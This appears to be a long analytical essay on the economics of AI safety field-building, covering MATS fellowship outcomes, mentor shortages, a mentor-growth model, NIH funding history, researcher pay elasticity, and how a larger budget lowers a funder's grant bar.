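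About three quarters of MATS fellows stay on for another six months or more. In November 2026 MATS reported that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni were working in the field. In May it had reported 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. The newer figure includes more recent graduates, who may need more time to find a job.

MATS reported that 61 per cent of one group were working full-time on AI safety five months after finishing their extension in 2024. But only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organizations, a third were independent researchers, and 17 per cent had found no work. Independent researchers often live on grants, so a high placement rate partly reflects how much grant money is available.

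The rate is also weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because people who get through such a selective process would often have found safety work anyway. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The last three help researchers get hired but don't make them better at research. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

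MATS planned three cohorts for 2026. If each has 120 fellows and three quarters of them stay in the field, the programme adds about 270 people a year. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, so MATS alone could expand the field by about a tenth every year.

### Why mentors are scarce

A mentor helps a fellow choose a question that is worth answering and small enough to finish in a few months. Later the mentor points out which results to distrust and when to drop the project. Researchers call this judgment research taste, and it is hard to learn from a course because much of it has never been written down. Kidd argues that training a researcher therefore often takes an apprenticeship, with a high drop-out rate and few people able to teach.

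| MATS summer programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's *Summer 2022* | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| MATS's *Summer 2025* | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| MATS's *Summer 2026* | 120 (planned) | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS had 14 times as many mentors in 2026 as in 2022, but only four times as many fellows. The field cannot have trained new mentors that quickly, so MATS must have recruited most of them from existing researchers. In 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, more than MATS took on, though some of the rest may have been too inexperienced.

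Employers describe a more serious shortage. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops. Organizations therefore hire people who need little supervision and rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. This prolongs the shortage, because juniors who cannot get a first job never learn to supervise others.

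Kidd says hiring managers tell him they have the money but cannot find candidates who meet their standards. He also says some managers at OpenAI already have 10 to 20 people reporting to them. He estimates that applications to MATS are growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year and the field by about 25 per cent, so rejections should keep rising.

MATS raises money to train researchers, so it has an incentive to find a shortage of them. It presents its interviews as impressions rather than a count. Some large organizations in its sample had people to supervise new staff but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

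### What safety teams say they need

MATS had asked similar questions in 31 interviews in early 2024. The resulting post, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Iterators design and run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Amplifiers manage people and projects.

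AI companies and small safety groups mostly wanted iterators. Groups of 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers even more, because their founders could no longer manage everyone. A typical request was for 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. One estimate, from a comment on the post, is that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators. At that ratio, doubling the 620 technical staff counted in 2025 would take about 60 to 125 new managers.

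Few groups wanted to hire connectors, but a survey of employers is bound to understate the need for them. One reader compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors tend to found organizations, so a shortage of them means that fewer organizations get started.

Later evidence fits the 2024 answers fairly well, though nobody has counted hires by type. An employee on Anthropic's interpretability team objected in 2024 that managers were the team's most important hire, which suggests the post understated AI companies' need for amplifiers. By late 2025 teams still wanted iterators most, but demand for amplifiers had grown. Most technical groups expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. John Teichman, who wrote the 2025 report, said MATS had not formally checked the 2024 findings but that they seemed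 directionally correct. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders.

### A model of mentor growth

How fast can the number of mentors grow if the field has to train its own? Suppose each mentor trains *s* people a year, a share *r* of them become mentors after *L* years, and mentors leave at a yearly rate *d*. If growth settles at a steady rate *g*, then

g + d = s × r × e^(−gL)

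The left side is the number of new mentors needed each year, per existing mentor, to replace those who leave and keep the total growing. The right side is the number who arrive. They were trained by the smaller group of mentors who were teaching *L* years ago, which the last term accounts for.

If 100 mentors each train three people a year and a tenth of those people become mentors, the group will eventually supply 30 new mentors a year. But if trainees take three years to become mentors, the 65 or so people who were mentoring three years ago trained this year's new mentors, so there are only 19 or 20 of them. If five of the 100 leave this year, the total grows by about 14 per cent.

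| Change from the basic case | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: s = 3, r = 0.1, L = 3, d = 0.05 | 14% | 4.8 |
| Twice the share become mentors (r = 0.2) | 24% | 2.9 |
| Mentors are ready after two years (L = 2) | 17% | 4.2 |
| Twice as many mentors leave (d = 0.10) | 11% | 6.1 |
| Each mentor trains fewer people (s = 1.2) | 5% | 13 |

The last row uses MATS's ratio for summer 2026 and assumes that each mentor teaches one cohort a year. A mentor who taught all three cohorts would train 3.6 people, so three a year is a generous figure for MATS alone, although mentors also train colleagues and doctoral students. Nobody has measured the other three inputs, so the results are much more useful for comparing changes than for forecasting.

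Doubling *s* has the same effect as doubling *r*, because they appear only as a product. If a mentor takes on twice as many fellows but each is half as likely to become a mentor, the expected number of new mentors stays the same.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the technical workforce grew by 21 per cent a year. The model gives that rate if about 15 per cent of trainees become mentors. But a workforce can grow faster than its supply of mentors for a few years if each manager takes on more people, and the interviews suggest that this has been happening. However, a simple projection has been too low before. The same author's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and he later counted 620.

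### What money can change

New money is easiest to spend on higher stipends. MATS paid fellows $15,000 in summer 2026, with $12,000 for computing, according to its recruitment notice. For winter 2027 it offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. Better pay may attract stronger applicants, but a programme that already rejects about 19 in 20 applicants does not need many more strong ones. Kidd said that most fellows spent far less on computing than the old budget allowed.

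Research managers can increase the number of people each mentor can train by planning projects with fellows and noticing when someone is stuck, so that mentors can spend their time on the science. A funder can also increase it by paying a researcher's employer to free up a day a week for mentoring, though the field loses that day of research.

More trainees would become mentors if they had longer to learn. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Money can pay for longer extensions and first jobs with a good manager, and can help keep mentors from leaving, mainly through pay. An earlier MATS survey found three alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

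The time it takes to become a mentor is the constraint that funding eases least. Researchers learn which projects are promising partly by spending months on some that turn out not to be. Working on three projects at once probably doesn't make someone learn three times as fast.

Training is also cheap. Stipends and full computing budgets for 120 fellows cost about $5.2 million at the new rates, or about $16 million a year for three cohorts. Even if housing, offices and staff made the total several times higher, it would be a small part of what funders are likely to give in 2026.

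### Hiring experienced people from outside

Universities and technology companies already employ many people who can lead research, and safety groups could hire them directly. In the model this adds a term *h*, the number of outside mentors hired each year as a share of existing ones:

g + d = s × r × e^(−gL) + h

If the field hires ten outsiders a year for every 100 mentors, growth in the basic case rises from 14 to 21 per cent, and the number of mentors doubles in 3.3 years instead of 4.8. That is a large gain from modest hiring, but the number hired has to grow with the field to sustain it.

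How well hiring from outside the field works depends on the job. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports that organizations often succeed in hiring amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Iterators may need six months or more of retraining, and connectors are nearly impossible to hire from outside because they need long practice in thinking about safety itself. According to the 2025 interviews, technically strong candidates for policy work often did not understand how government works. Former officials would already have that understanding, which is the hardest skill to teach.

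Yet the 2024 post also found that too few managers were moving in from other fields to meet demand. Pay may be one reason. Another is probably that organizations want a reference from a safety researcher they know, which an experienced manager from a hospital or a chip company doesn't have. The fellowships also suit younger people. The median MATS fellow is 27, and only about 15 per cent of fellows have a doctorate.

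Programmes for older recruits are starting to appear. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving a job to enter the field, and Kidd said MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. AI companies also move their own engineers into roles that build safety methods into products, a source of recruits that nonprofits lack.

The case for hiring outsiders is good when they are managers, engineers or former officials, but much weaker when they would choose the direction of research. An able newcomer with poor judgment about safety could lead a whole team into work of little value. Hiring outsiders could plausibly raise growth to 20 or 25 per cent a year, but funding may more than triple in 2026 alone.

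### When the growth stops: the National Institutes of Health

American biomedicine shows the risk of expanding training during a temporary funding surge. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Universities borrowed to expand and hired more researchers, many in jobs that depended on grants. They also took on more graduate students and postdocs (recent PhDs working in someone else's laboratory). Congress then nearly froze the budget, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6 per cent less than in 2004 after inflation.

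Scientists competed hardest for the R01, the grant that lets a researcher run their own laboratory. Applications rose from 24,240 in 1998 to 29,573 in 2003, according to *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (The Finch and Pea, 2012). Success rates fell from over 30 per cent to 20 per cent by 2006. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen showed in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) that researchers responded by submitting more proposals, until they needed about two for every award. Gomez Diaz found in *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (2012) that researchers were spending significantly more of their time writing proposals.

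Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012) explain in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* that the way NIH pays for grants made the swings worse. A typical grant lasts four years, and NIH pays each year's instalment out of that year's budget. In a steady state, $75 of every $100 goes to grants from earlier years and $25 to new ones. If the budget falls by 5 per cent, the older grants still take $75, so new grants fall from $25 to $20, a cut of 20 per cent. The number of competing R01 grants rose by 15 per cent during the doubling and then fell by 20 per cent in three years.

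Much of the harm fell on young scientists. Established researchers were better placed to win the new money, and the average age at which scientists won their first R01, which had been rising for decades, jumped by about two years. The economist Adam Jaffe concluded in *Double research funding?* that the surge had hurt American life scientists. It is less clear that it hurt science. Freeman and Van Reenen note that the number of American biomedical papers kept growing at about the old pace, but a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

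The mentor model produces the same kind of glut. In the basic case, a field with 100 mentors has about 19 openings for new mentors each year, 14 from growth and five from departures. If growth stops, only the five from departures remain. Trainees from earlier years keep arriving, so about 19 people compete for those five openings in the first year, rising to 30 after three years if training continues at the same rate.

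AI safety differs from biomedicine in two ways that should soften such a fall. Many foundations commit the full amount of a multi-year grant when they approve it, so old grants don't use up part of later budgets as they do at NIH. People with machine learning skills can also find other work more easily than most biologists, though the field would then lose them. But AI safety funding is growing much faster than NIH's did, and much of the new money depends on one company's share price.

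The NIH studies also suggest how to limit the damage. Larson and colleagues compared different ways of doubling a budget in five years. With equal yearly increases, new grants rose by 80 per cent in the first year and fell by 31 per cent when growth ended. A small first increase followed by larger ones limited the first-year rise to 42 per cent and avoided the later fall. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed adding some money to every grant for a reserve that would support researchers when spending levelled off. A safety donor could similarly set aside enough money with each fellowship it funds now to pay for a year or two of work afterwards.

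## What extra money does to salaries and grant sizes

When donors add money to a field short of researchers, some of it usually funds more research and some raises the cost of the same research. The split depends on how many more people enter the field when pay rises. Economists who have measured this for scientists and engineers disagree about the answer.

### How a budget divides between staff and pay

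Supply elasticity, written ε, is the percentage by which the number of qualified workers rises when pay rises by one per cent. Suppose a field spends its whole budget *B* on *N* workers who each earn *w*. Then

B = w × N

N = k × w^ε

The constant *k* reflects the size of the pool. Putting the second line into the first gives B = k × w^(1+ε). Pay therefore rises with the budget to the power 1/(1+ε), and staff numbers rise with the budget to the power ε/(1+ε). A tenfold budget works out like this:

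| Elasticity (ε) | Pay rises | Staff rise | Share of the extra money spent on raises for existing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8 times | 1.5 times | 65% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 24% |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 13% |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 6.8 times | 5% |

By the same arithmetic, a new employee costs more than their salary. Take a group with 50 staff on $200,000 each and an elasticity of 1. To grow to 60 people, it must raise pay by 20 per cent, to $240,000, which takes its wage bill from $10 million to $14.4 million. Each of the ten new hires therefore adds $440,000, made up of their own $240,000 salary and $200,000 in raises for existing staff. A group can try paying only the new hires more, but existing staff tend to find out.

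The formula applies only to what employers spend on staff, which lags well behind what funders commit. If the sixfold rise in Coefficient's yearly commitments since 2024 had gone immediately into wages, average pay would have risen about fourfold, given how little the workforce grew. There is no sign of a rise that large in the current figures.

Elasticity also grows with time. Over one year a raise can attract only people who already have the skills, but over five years it can also persuade students to acquire them.

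### What earlier surges did to scientists' pay

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data on wages and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closest to defence. Most research spending goes on salaries, and he judged the supply of researchers to be quite inelastic. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher pay as additional research.

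If all research spending went on salaries, that would match an elasticity of roughly 2 to 3.3. Some of the money buys equipment, so the figure for researchers alone must be lower. Even so, his estimate is far from the worst row of the table. His second finding, that the higher wages also raised costs for companies that got no federal money and so displaced some of their research, may matter more to a donor.

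Later studies mostly find a smaller effect on pay. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) used data on firms from 1997 to 2004 to study a Dutch scheme that covers part of researchers' wages. When the covered fraction rose by 10 per cent, researchers' pay rose by about 2 per cent at first and 2.4 per cent in the long run. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found that subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20 per cent more than research employment. If higher pay accounts for the whole gap, the elasticity of researcher supply is about 5.

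*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) challenges Goolsbee most directly. It covers 26 industries across the rich countries of the OECD, along with thousands of French firms. It uses changes in defence spending to separate cause from effect, since military budgets depend more on wars and elections than on the state of an industry. A 10 per cent rise in government-funded research increased privately funded research in the same industry by 5 to 6 per cent, rather than displacing it. Employment of researchers also rose much more than their pay. The paper suggests that researchers may have moved in from other industries or countries.

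The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence for the main result. It rests mainly on simple correlations, and the defence-based estimates for the OECD countries and the French firms were too imprecise to be conclusive. The French comparisons are also between firms or industries in the same year, so they would miss the effect Goolsbee was worried about, which is extra money raising the pay of every scientist in the country.

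I think the two results conflict less than they appear to. A country cannot quickly find more physicists, but one industry can hire them from another. AI safety is small compared with the AI industry, so its hiring of engineers and ordinary machine learning researchers is more like one industry hiring from another.

The doubling of the NIH budget, which did lasting damage to young scientists' careers, shows that extra money can increase the supply of researchers much more in some jobs than in others within one profession. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the budget grew by 76 per cent after general inflation, but by 66 per cent after inflation in biomedical research prices. The price of research inputs therefore rose only about 6 per cent more than prices in general. The number of postdocs rose quickly, largely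 because laboratories could recruit foreign-born PhDs, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed.

AI safety probably has the same split. Entry-level applicants already far outnumber the places, so money can add juniors without raising their pay much. An elasticity of 0.2 is believable for experienced people who can choose a research direction, at least for a few years. No one has estimated the elasticity for either group.

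There is a case for spending on training as well as on pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, made this case for American science, warning that research subsidies do little unless the supply of scientists responds. Van Reenen (2021), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, adds that a larger supply of researchers raises output and lowers its cost. But Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, rate direct funding and tax credits as the most productive options in the short run.

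### What people earn now

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that pay ranges from around $50,000 a year for a postdoc to about a million dollars for most researchers at the leading labs and over $30 million for a few stars. These estimates are rough. Job adverts and visa filings give firmer figures, but only for base salaries, which exclude shares and bonuses. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was advertising $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. The wider ranges in the table come from PYMNTS's *AI Startups*, which draws on Business Insider's reading of US visa filings. The start-up figure comes from Fore (2026).

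| Worker | Yearly pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI postdoc | About $50,000 | Rough estimate |
| MATS fellow, summer 2026 | $65,000 | $15,000 for 12 weeks, scaled up to a year |
| US civil servant | Just under $200,000 | Top of the ordinary federal scale |
| Software engineer at a venture-backed start-up | $200,000 | Median base offer, early 2026 |
| OpenAI technical staff | $200,000–530,000 | Base pay of 29 visa holders |
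| Anthropic technical staff | $300,000–690,000 | Base pay of 14 visa holders |
| Typical researcher at a leading lab | About $1 million | Rough estimate, all pay |
| Star researcher at a leading lab | Over $30 million | Rough estimate, all pay |

The lab figures don't separate safety staff from other staff, but the labs recruit both from the same pool, so safety researchers there presumably earn something similar. The federal pay scale matters for the American government's AI testing centre, which competes for the same people, though agencies can sometimes pay above it through special arrangements.

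Pay at safety nonprofits is harder to determine. American ones must list the pay of their officers and best-paid staff in annual tax returns, but the returns for 2026 will not be public until late 2027 at the earliest. Total funding gives a rough ceiling on average pay. Donors gave $566 million in 2025, or about $515,000 for each of some 1,100 staff. Actual pay must be far lower, because the same money covers computing, offices, students and later years.

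One sign of recent pay inflation inside the field is MATS's stipend, which is 28 per cent higher for winter 2027 than for summer 2026, if the programme stays the same length. According to Fore, start-up engineers' median offer rose by 25 per cent.

### Whether labs or donors set the rate

The AI labs set the market salary for engineers and machine learning researchers. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, nearly five times the staff of all self-described safety organizations in late 2025, and in August it had more than 500 jobs open. Donors can hardly change salaries in a market that large, and they could not match them either. Paying the field's 620 technical staff counted in 2025 a million dollars each would have cost $620 million a year, more than the whole field received.

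According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, nonprofit AI laboratories must either win over increasingly wary donors or become companies. Safety nonprofits face the same competitors for staff, but many of their employees accept less money to do work they think is important. The salaries they need to offer therefore depend on how large a pay cut people will take, which varies a lot from person to person.

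Donors have much more influence over salaries for jobs with no close equivalent at a lab. Theoretical alignment research, field-building and some policy work exist largely because philanthropists pay for them. Coefficient supplies more than half of the money, so its view of a reasonable salary probably largely determines what these jobs pay. The formula applies fully to these jobs, and a funder that doubles its budget can drive up the salaries it has to pay.

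Anthropic's listing pushes the cost of hiring for safety groups both up and down. Rising share prices make lab jobs more attractive, but they also make existing staff rich, and someone with several million dollars can afford to take a nonprofit salary. Transformer reported that in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Many more will be able to sell in spring 2027, so safety groups may find some experienced people easier to hire then.

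### When higher pay is worth it

The simplest argument against higher pay is that a raise produces no extra research if the recipient would have stayed and worked just as hard without it. From a donor's perspective, that raise is a transfer to a fairly well-off professional, and the money could have funded a project below the funding bar instead.

Some of the people attracted by higher pay were already doing useful work. If a university researcher moves to a nonprofit to study the same question at three times the salary, the field gains only whatever extra time and freedom the new job allows, and the university loses a teacher. A government evaluator who moves leaves a gap that a nonprofit cannot fill, because only the government can act on the results. This is the displacement Goolsbee described, except that it affects universities and public agencies instead of companies without federal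 money.

Salaries are also hard to cut. Suppose the group with 50 staff raises pay from $200,000 to $300,000 while money is plentiful, and its funding then falls back to $10 million. It can keep only 33 people, instead of the 50 it could have kept at the old salaries. When NIH's budget stopped growing, the agency trimmed its continuing grants, and the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories fell by 9 per cent, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. A fixed-term supplement or one-off bonus carries less of this risk than a permanent raise, though it probably attracts fewer people.

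On the other hand, higher pay can draw people away from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. This adds to safety research and may also reduce capabilities research, though I doubt the reduction is worth much. A lab with hundreds of vacancies and plenty of money will hire the next candidate, so it loses only the difference between the two people, which may be large for an exceptional researcher but is small for most engineers. The gain to safety is more reliable, especially from managers and senior researchers, whom the field lacks.

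Low pay has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. It puts off people with families or from poor backgrounds, as Todd said of frugality, and those who stay may spend time looking for better jobs. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post about how effective altruism should handle new wealth, quotes the blogger Ozy in favour of paying charity staff well above the usual nonprofit rate, while insisting on getting the most from each dollar. These positions are compatible, because a $50,000 raise is very good value for a funder if it keeps a mentor who would take a year to replace.

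A funder can get some idea of whether higher salaries would help by asking grantees who turned down their offers, who left, and where each new employee worked before. If nobody is leaving and candidates accept the first offer, a general raise would probably be wasted. If good candidates often turn down jobs similar to those at AI labs, that is evidence of underpayment.

### Overheads, offices and events

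A larger grant does not necessarily mean a larger project. Its size is roughly

grant = staff × pay × (1 + overhead rate) × years

Suppose a group received $1 million for one year and now asks for $3 million for two. If pay has risen by 25 per cent and the overhead rate is unchanged, the new grant would fund only 20 per cent more staff. That may be reasonable, but a funder that reports the tripling as growth in the field's capacity would be overstating that growth.

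Higher salaries can automatically increase overhead, the charge for administration and buildings, because many universities set it as a percentage of a project's other costs. At a rate of 50 per cent, a researcher with a $200,000 salary costs the funder $300,000. If the salary rises to $300,000, the funder pays $450,000, even though the researcher uses the same office and administrative support. A fixed sum per person would avoid this, though a funder could offer it more easily to nonprofits than to universities with standard rates.

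Extra money affects office costs differently from salaries, because safety groups rent a tiny share of the offices in San Francisco or London and their spending cannot push up rents. If a group's rent doubles while its staff and the local market stay the same, the group has chosen a better office. That can still be worth the money. A $20,000 desk near other safety researchers covers its cost if it makes someone on a $200,000 salary 10 per cent more productive, and a $60,000 desk would have to make them 30 per cent more productive.

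Events take up attendees' time, and the most useful guests are usually the scarce senior people. A two-day retreat for 40 people who each earn $200,000 a year uses about $60,000 of their working time, before flights and food. Guests who travel for free don't see this cost, and may attend events they wouldn't have paid for from their own budgets.

Growing quickly adds expenses. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises faster than growth, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. A safety group that triples in a year has to pay recruiters, move offices and take its best researchers away from research to interview candidates. Some of the spending that looks extravagant in a fast-growing group's budget comes from growing so quickly, and a slower schedule of grants would reduce it.

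## How far the funding bar would fall

Higher pay makes each project more expensive. A funder with a larger budget also goes further down its list of projects, so its last grant does less good even if prices stay the same. The few published guesses imply that, with the same projects to choose from, multiplying the AI safety budget by ten would cut the value of the last dollar to between a tenth and a quarter of what it is now. Whether that is a problem depends on what else donors could do with the money.

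### How a funder sets the bar

The funder in the ten-project example chose its bar first. A funder with a fixed budget can instead fund projects from the top of its ranking down until the money runs out, and the last project funded then sets the bar. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* describes something close to this. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did the exercise in the winter after FTX collapsed, when a fall in Meta's share price had also reduced its funds.

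Each team leader ranked the grants their team had made in the previous 18 months. Holden Karnofsky, one of the organization's founders, merged the lists and added some grants by FTX's funders. One grant ranked above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Some large grants were listed in parts, because the first $1 million for a group can be worth far more than the next. Karnofsky then asked how much yearly spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 per cent, that is about 8 per cent of the starting capital a year for 20 years, or 5.5 per cent for 50.

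He divided the list into tiers and decided to fund everything in the top four. Fifth-tier grants could also qualify, for example if they took little time to investigate. About 40 per cent of the dollars granted in those 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and 70 per cent in the top five.

This bar comes from the budget, so new money lowers it even if nobody has learned anything about the projects. Karnofsky thought a bar based on the estimated value of present and future grants would be better in theory, but he had never seen estimates he trusted more than his informal judgment. He also could not publish the bar as a number, because it consisted of examples his staff knew. One reader suggested each tier was accurate only to within one tier.

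### The usual model

Economists usually describe the decline with a single number, η (eta), which is roughly the percentage by which the bar falls when the budget rises by one per cent:

new bar = old bar × (new budget ÷ old budget)^−η

The middle column of the table uses the growth in the field's funding from 2025 to 2026, about 3.3 times by Manifund's count.

| η | Bar after a 3.3-fold rise | Bar after a tenfold rise | Average value of the extra money in a tenfold rise |
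|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% of the old bar | 32% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 20% | 37% |
| 1 | 31% | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 10% |

With η = 1, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. With η = 2, no amount of new money could add more good than the old budget would have done if every dollar in it had been only as useful as its last dollar.

Rising pay accounts for part of η. If the elasticity of labor supply is ε, the number of people that one more dollar adds is proportional to the budget raised to the power −1/(1+ε). An elasticity of 1 therefore gives η = 0.5 even if every new recruit is as good as the existing staff. Any decline in the quality of people or projects raises η further.

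### What makes the bar fall quickly or slowly

The bar falls fastest when a few projects are far better than the rest. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows why. Suppose that the amount of money that projects of at least quality *x* can use is proportional to x^(−α), a common pattern for very unequal quantities such as wealth. A funder that spends *B* on the best projects can fund down to the quality at which that amount equals *B*, so the bar is proportional to B^(−1/α), and η = 1/α.

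A funder can estimate η from its own grants by checking what share of its budget goes to projects at least twice as good as the weakest one it funds. A share of 25 per cent suggests that η is 0.5, 50 per cent suggests 1 and about 70 per cent suggests 2.

η need not stay constant as the budget grows. In the earlier example of ten $1 million projects, the bar falls from 10 to 3 as the budget rises from $4 million to $8 million, which implies an η of about 1.7. Between $7 million and $10 million it falls from 5 to 1, and η is about 4.5, because the list has nearly run out.

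How fast the bar falls also depends on the kind of work. In *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, Berger and Oehlsen (2023) assumed that returns to research and advocacy are close to logarithmic (an η of about 1) because such work depends on people. They expected returns to decline more slowly for the programmes that GiveWell recommends, many of which distribute cheap medicines and can expand to more districts. Most AI safety spending is on research and advocacy. Open Philanthropy used the same power-law form for its own opportunities when it planned its 2022 gift to GiveWell, and called the model "abstract, assumptions-driven".

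The funding bar falls less if extra money leads to new projects. If a tenfold rise in funding triples the number of projects at every level of quality, the bar falls only as far as it would after a 3.3-fold rise with no new projects. With η = 1, it ends at 30 per cent of its old level instead of 10. Coefficient says its technical grants tripled at about the same impact per dollar, which may be an example. New projects take time to appear, so a sudden surge should lower the bar more than a gradual one of the same size.

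### Published bars

The most detailed public record comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small effective altruist fund unconnected with FTX's Future Fund. Its grants averaged about $35,000 in the year to March 2023. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023, as donations fell and applications improved. That month the Long-Term Future Fund published invented but representative examples of what it would add at each budget:

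| Money for six months | Threshold | A grant it would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not stated | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new failures in leading models ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to try a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
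| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year in a new subject for a computer scientist whose last grant led to little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers think unimportant ($2,000) |

The examples clearly get weaker, and the change between $1 million and $5 million looks smaller than the one between $5 million and $10 million. But nobody can calculate η from them, because a score of 3 does not mean 50 per cent more good than a score of 2, and the managers score carefully only near the threshold.

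All of these figures come from a time when funding was short. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund described promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. *The grant decision boundary*, which the fund published later, listed more borderline cases, including six months of independent work on detecting deception. Small grants to individuals are also a poor guide to what happens when a funder has another billion dollars to spend.

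Open Philanthropy has published a numerical bar only for global health. In July 2022 each dollar granted had to do 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. By October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen put the bar at slightly over 2,000 times, which meant preventing the loss of a year of healthy life for about $50. They said the bar had risen because assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, more of the money might go to catastrophic risks, and new programmes had found better uses for it.

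If η were about 1.4, a one-third budget cut alone would produce a rise of that size. The actual η could be lower, because better opportunities also raised the bar, or higher, because the 2022 figure may already have reflected part of the fall in assets. Spending also follows the bar only loosely. Open Philanthropy had already promised its programme officers budgets that covered about three quarters of the global health spending planned for 2024 outside GiveWell, and Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to fall below the bar.

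### Estimates of η for AI safety

Nobody has measured η for AI safety. The most explicit guess is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how fast donors should spend. It assumes that yearly research output grows with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling spending produces 23 per cent more research. The value of the last dollar then falls with η = 0.7 for research, compared with 0.8 for money spent on influencing AI developers. Cook's range for research is 0.4 to 0.9, and he says he spent "at least five minutes" on each input, and sometimes no more.

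In their model, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence grow, so the first dollars can be worth less than later ones. Multiplying their assumed starting capital of $4 billion by ten makes expected success about 2.1 times as high, which is the increase a constant η of about 0.7 would give.

According to Open Philanthropy (2022), the head of its team that funded effective altruist community-building thought the best tenth of the team's grantmaking was at least ten times as good per dollar as the worst tenth, although all of it was above the bar. If the power law holds and these are tenths of the money spent, this implies an η of at least 0.6. This is one person's judgment, and the value of grants may vary more in community-building than in research.

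These guesses and Berger and Oehlsen's assumption put η between 0.6 and 1. They all come from the same small circle of funders and researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Saturation in foreign aid

Under the power law, the last dollar always does some good. But some economists who study foreign aid have found a saturation point beyond which more aid slows a country's growth. They regress growth across countries on aid and aid squared. A positive coefficient on aid and a negative one on aid squared imply that growth peaks at some level of aid.

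Henrik Hansen and Finn Tarp estimated in 2001 that the benefit of aid peaks when aid reaches about 25 per cent of a country's GDP, and Robert Lensink and Howard White put the peak at about 50 per cent. A 2003 review by Michael Clemens and Steven Radelet gave a range of 15 to 45 per cent. In these models the value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the peak. With a peak at 25 per cent, an extra dollar to a country already receiving 10 per cent of its GDP in aid does 60 per cent as much as the first dollar, and at 20 per cent of GDP it does a fifth as much.

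Critics object that donors send more aid to countries in crisis, which makes aid look less effective than it is. They add that few countries receive aid worth more than a quarter of their GDP, so a handful of small, unusual economies determine where the peak falls. Aid totals also mix road-building with famine relief, which nobody expects to raise growth within a few years. When David Roodman reran seven well-known studies of aid and growth in 2007, most of their findings weakened or disappeared after modest changes to the method or the sample.

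The useful lesson for AI safety is that extra money can do harm when the people who manage it are already busy. In poor countries, ministry staff can spend their time hosting donors' missions and writing separate reports for each donor. A safety group with 15 funders and one operations manager can have the same problem. The percentages do not carry over, because AI safety nonprofits depend almost entirely on donations and there is no GDP to compare those donations with.

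### When a lower bar is right

A funder with more money should usually accept weaker projects, because they would still do some good. If its budget in the ten-project example rises from $4 million to $8 million, it should lower its bar from 10 to 3 and fund the projects that scored 8, 6, 5 and 3, provided it has no better use for the money.

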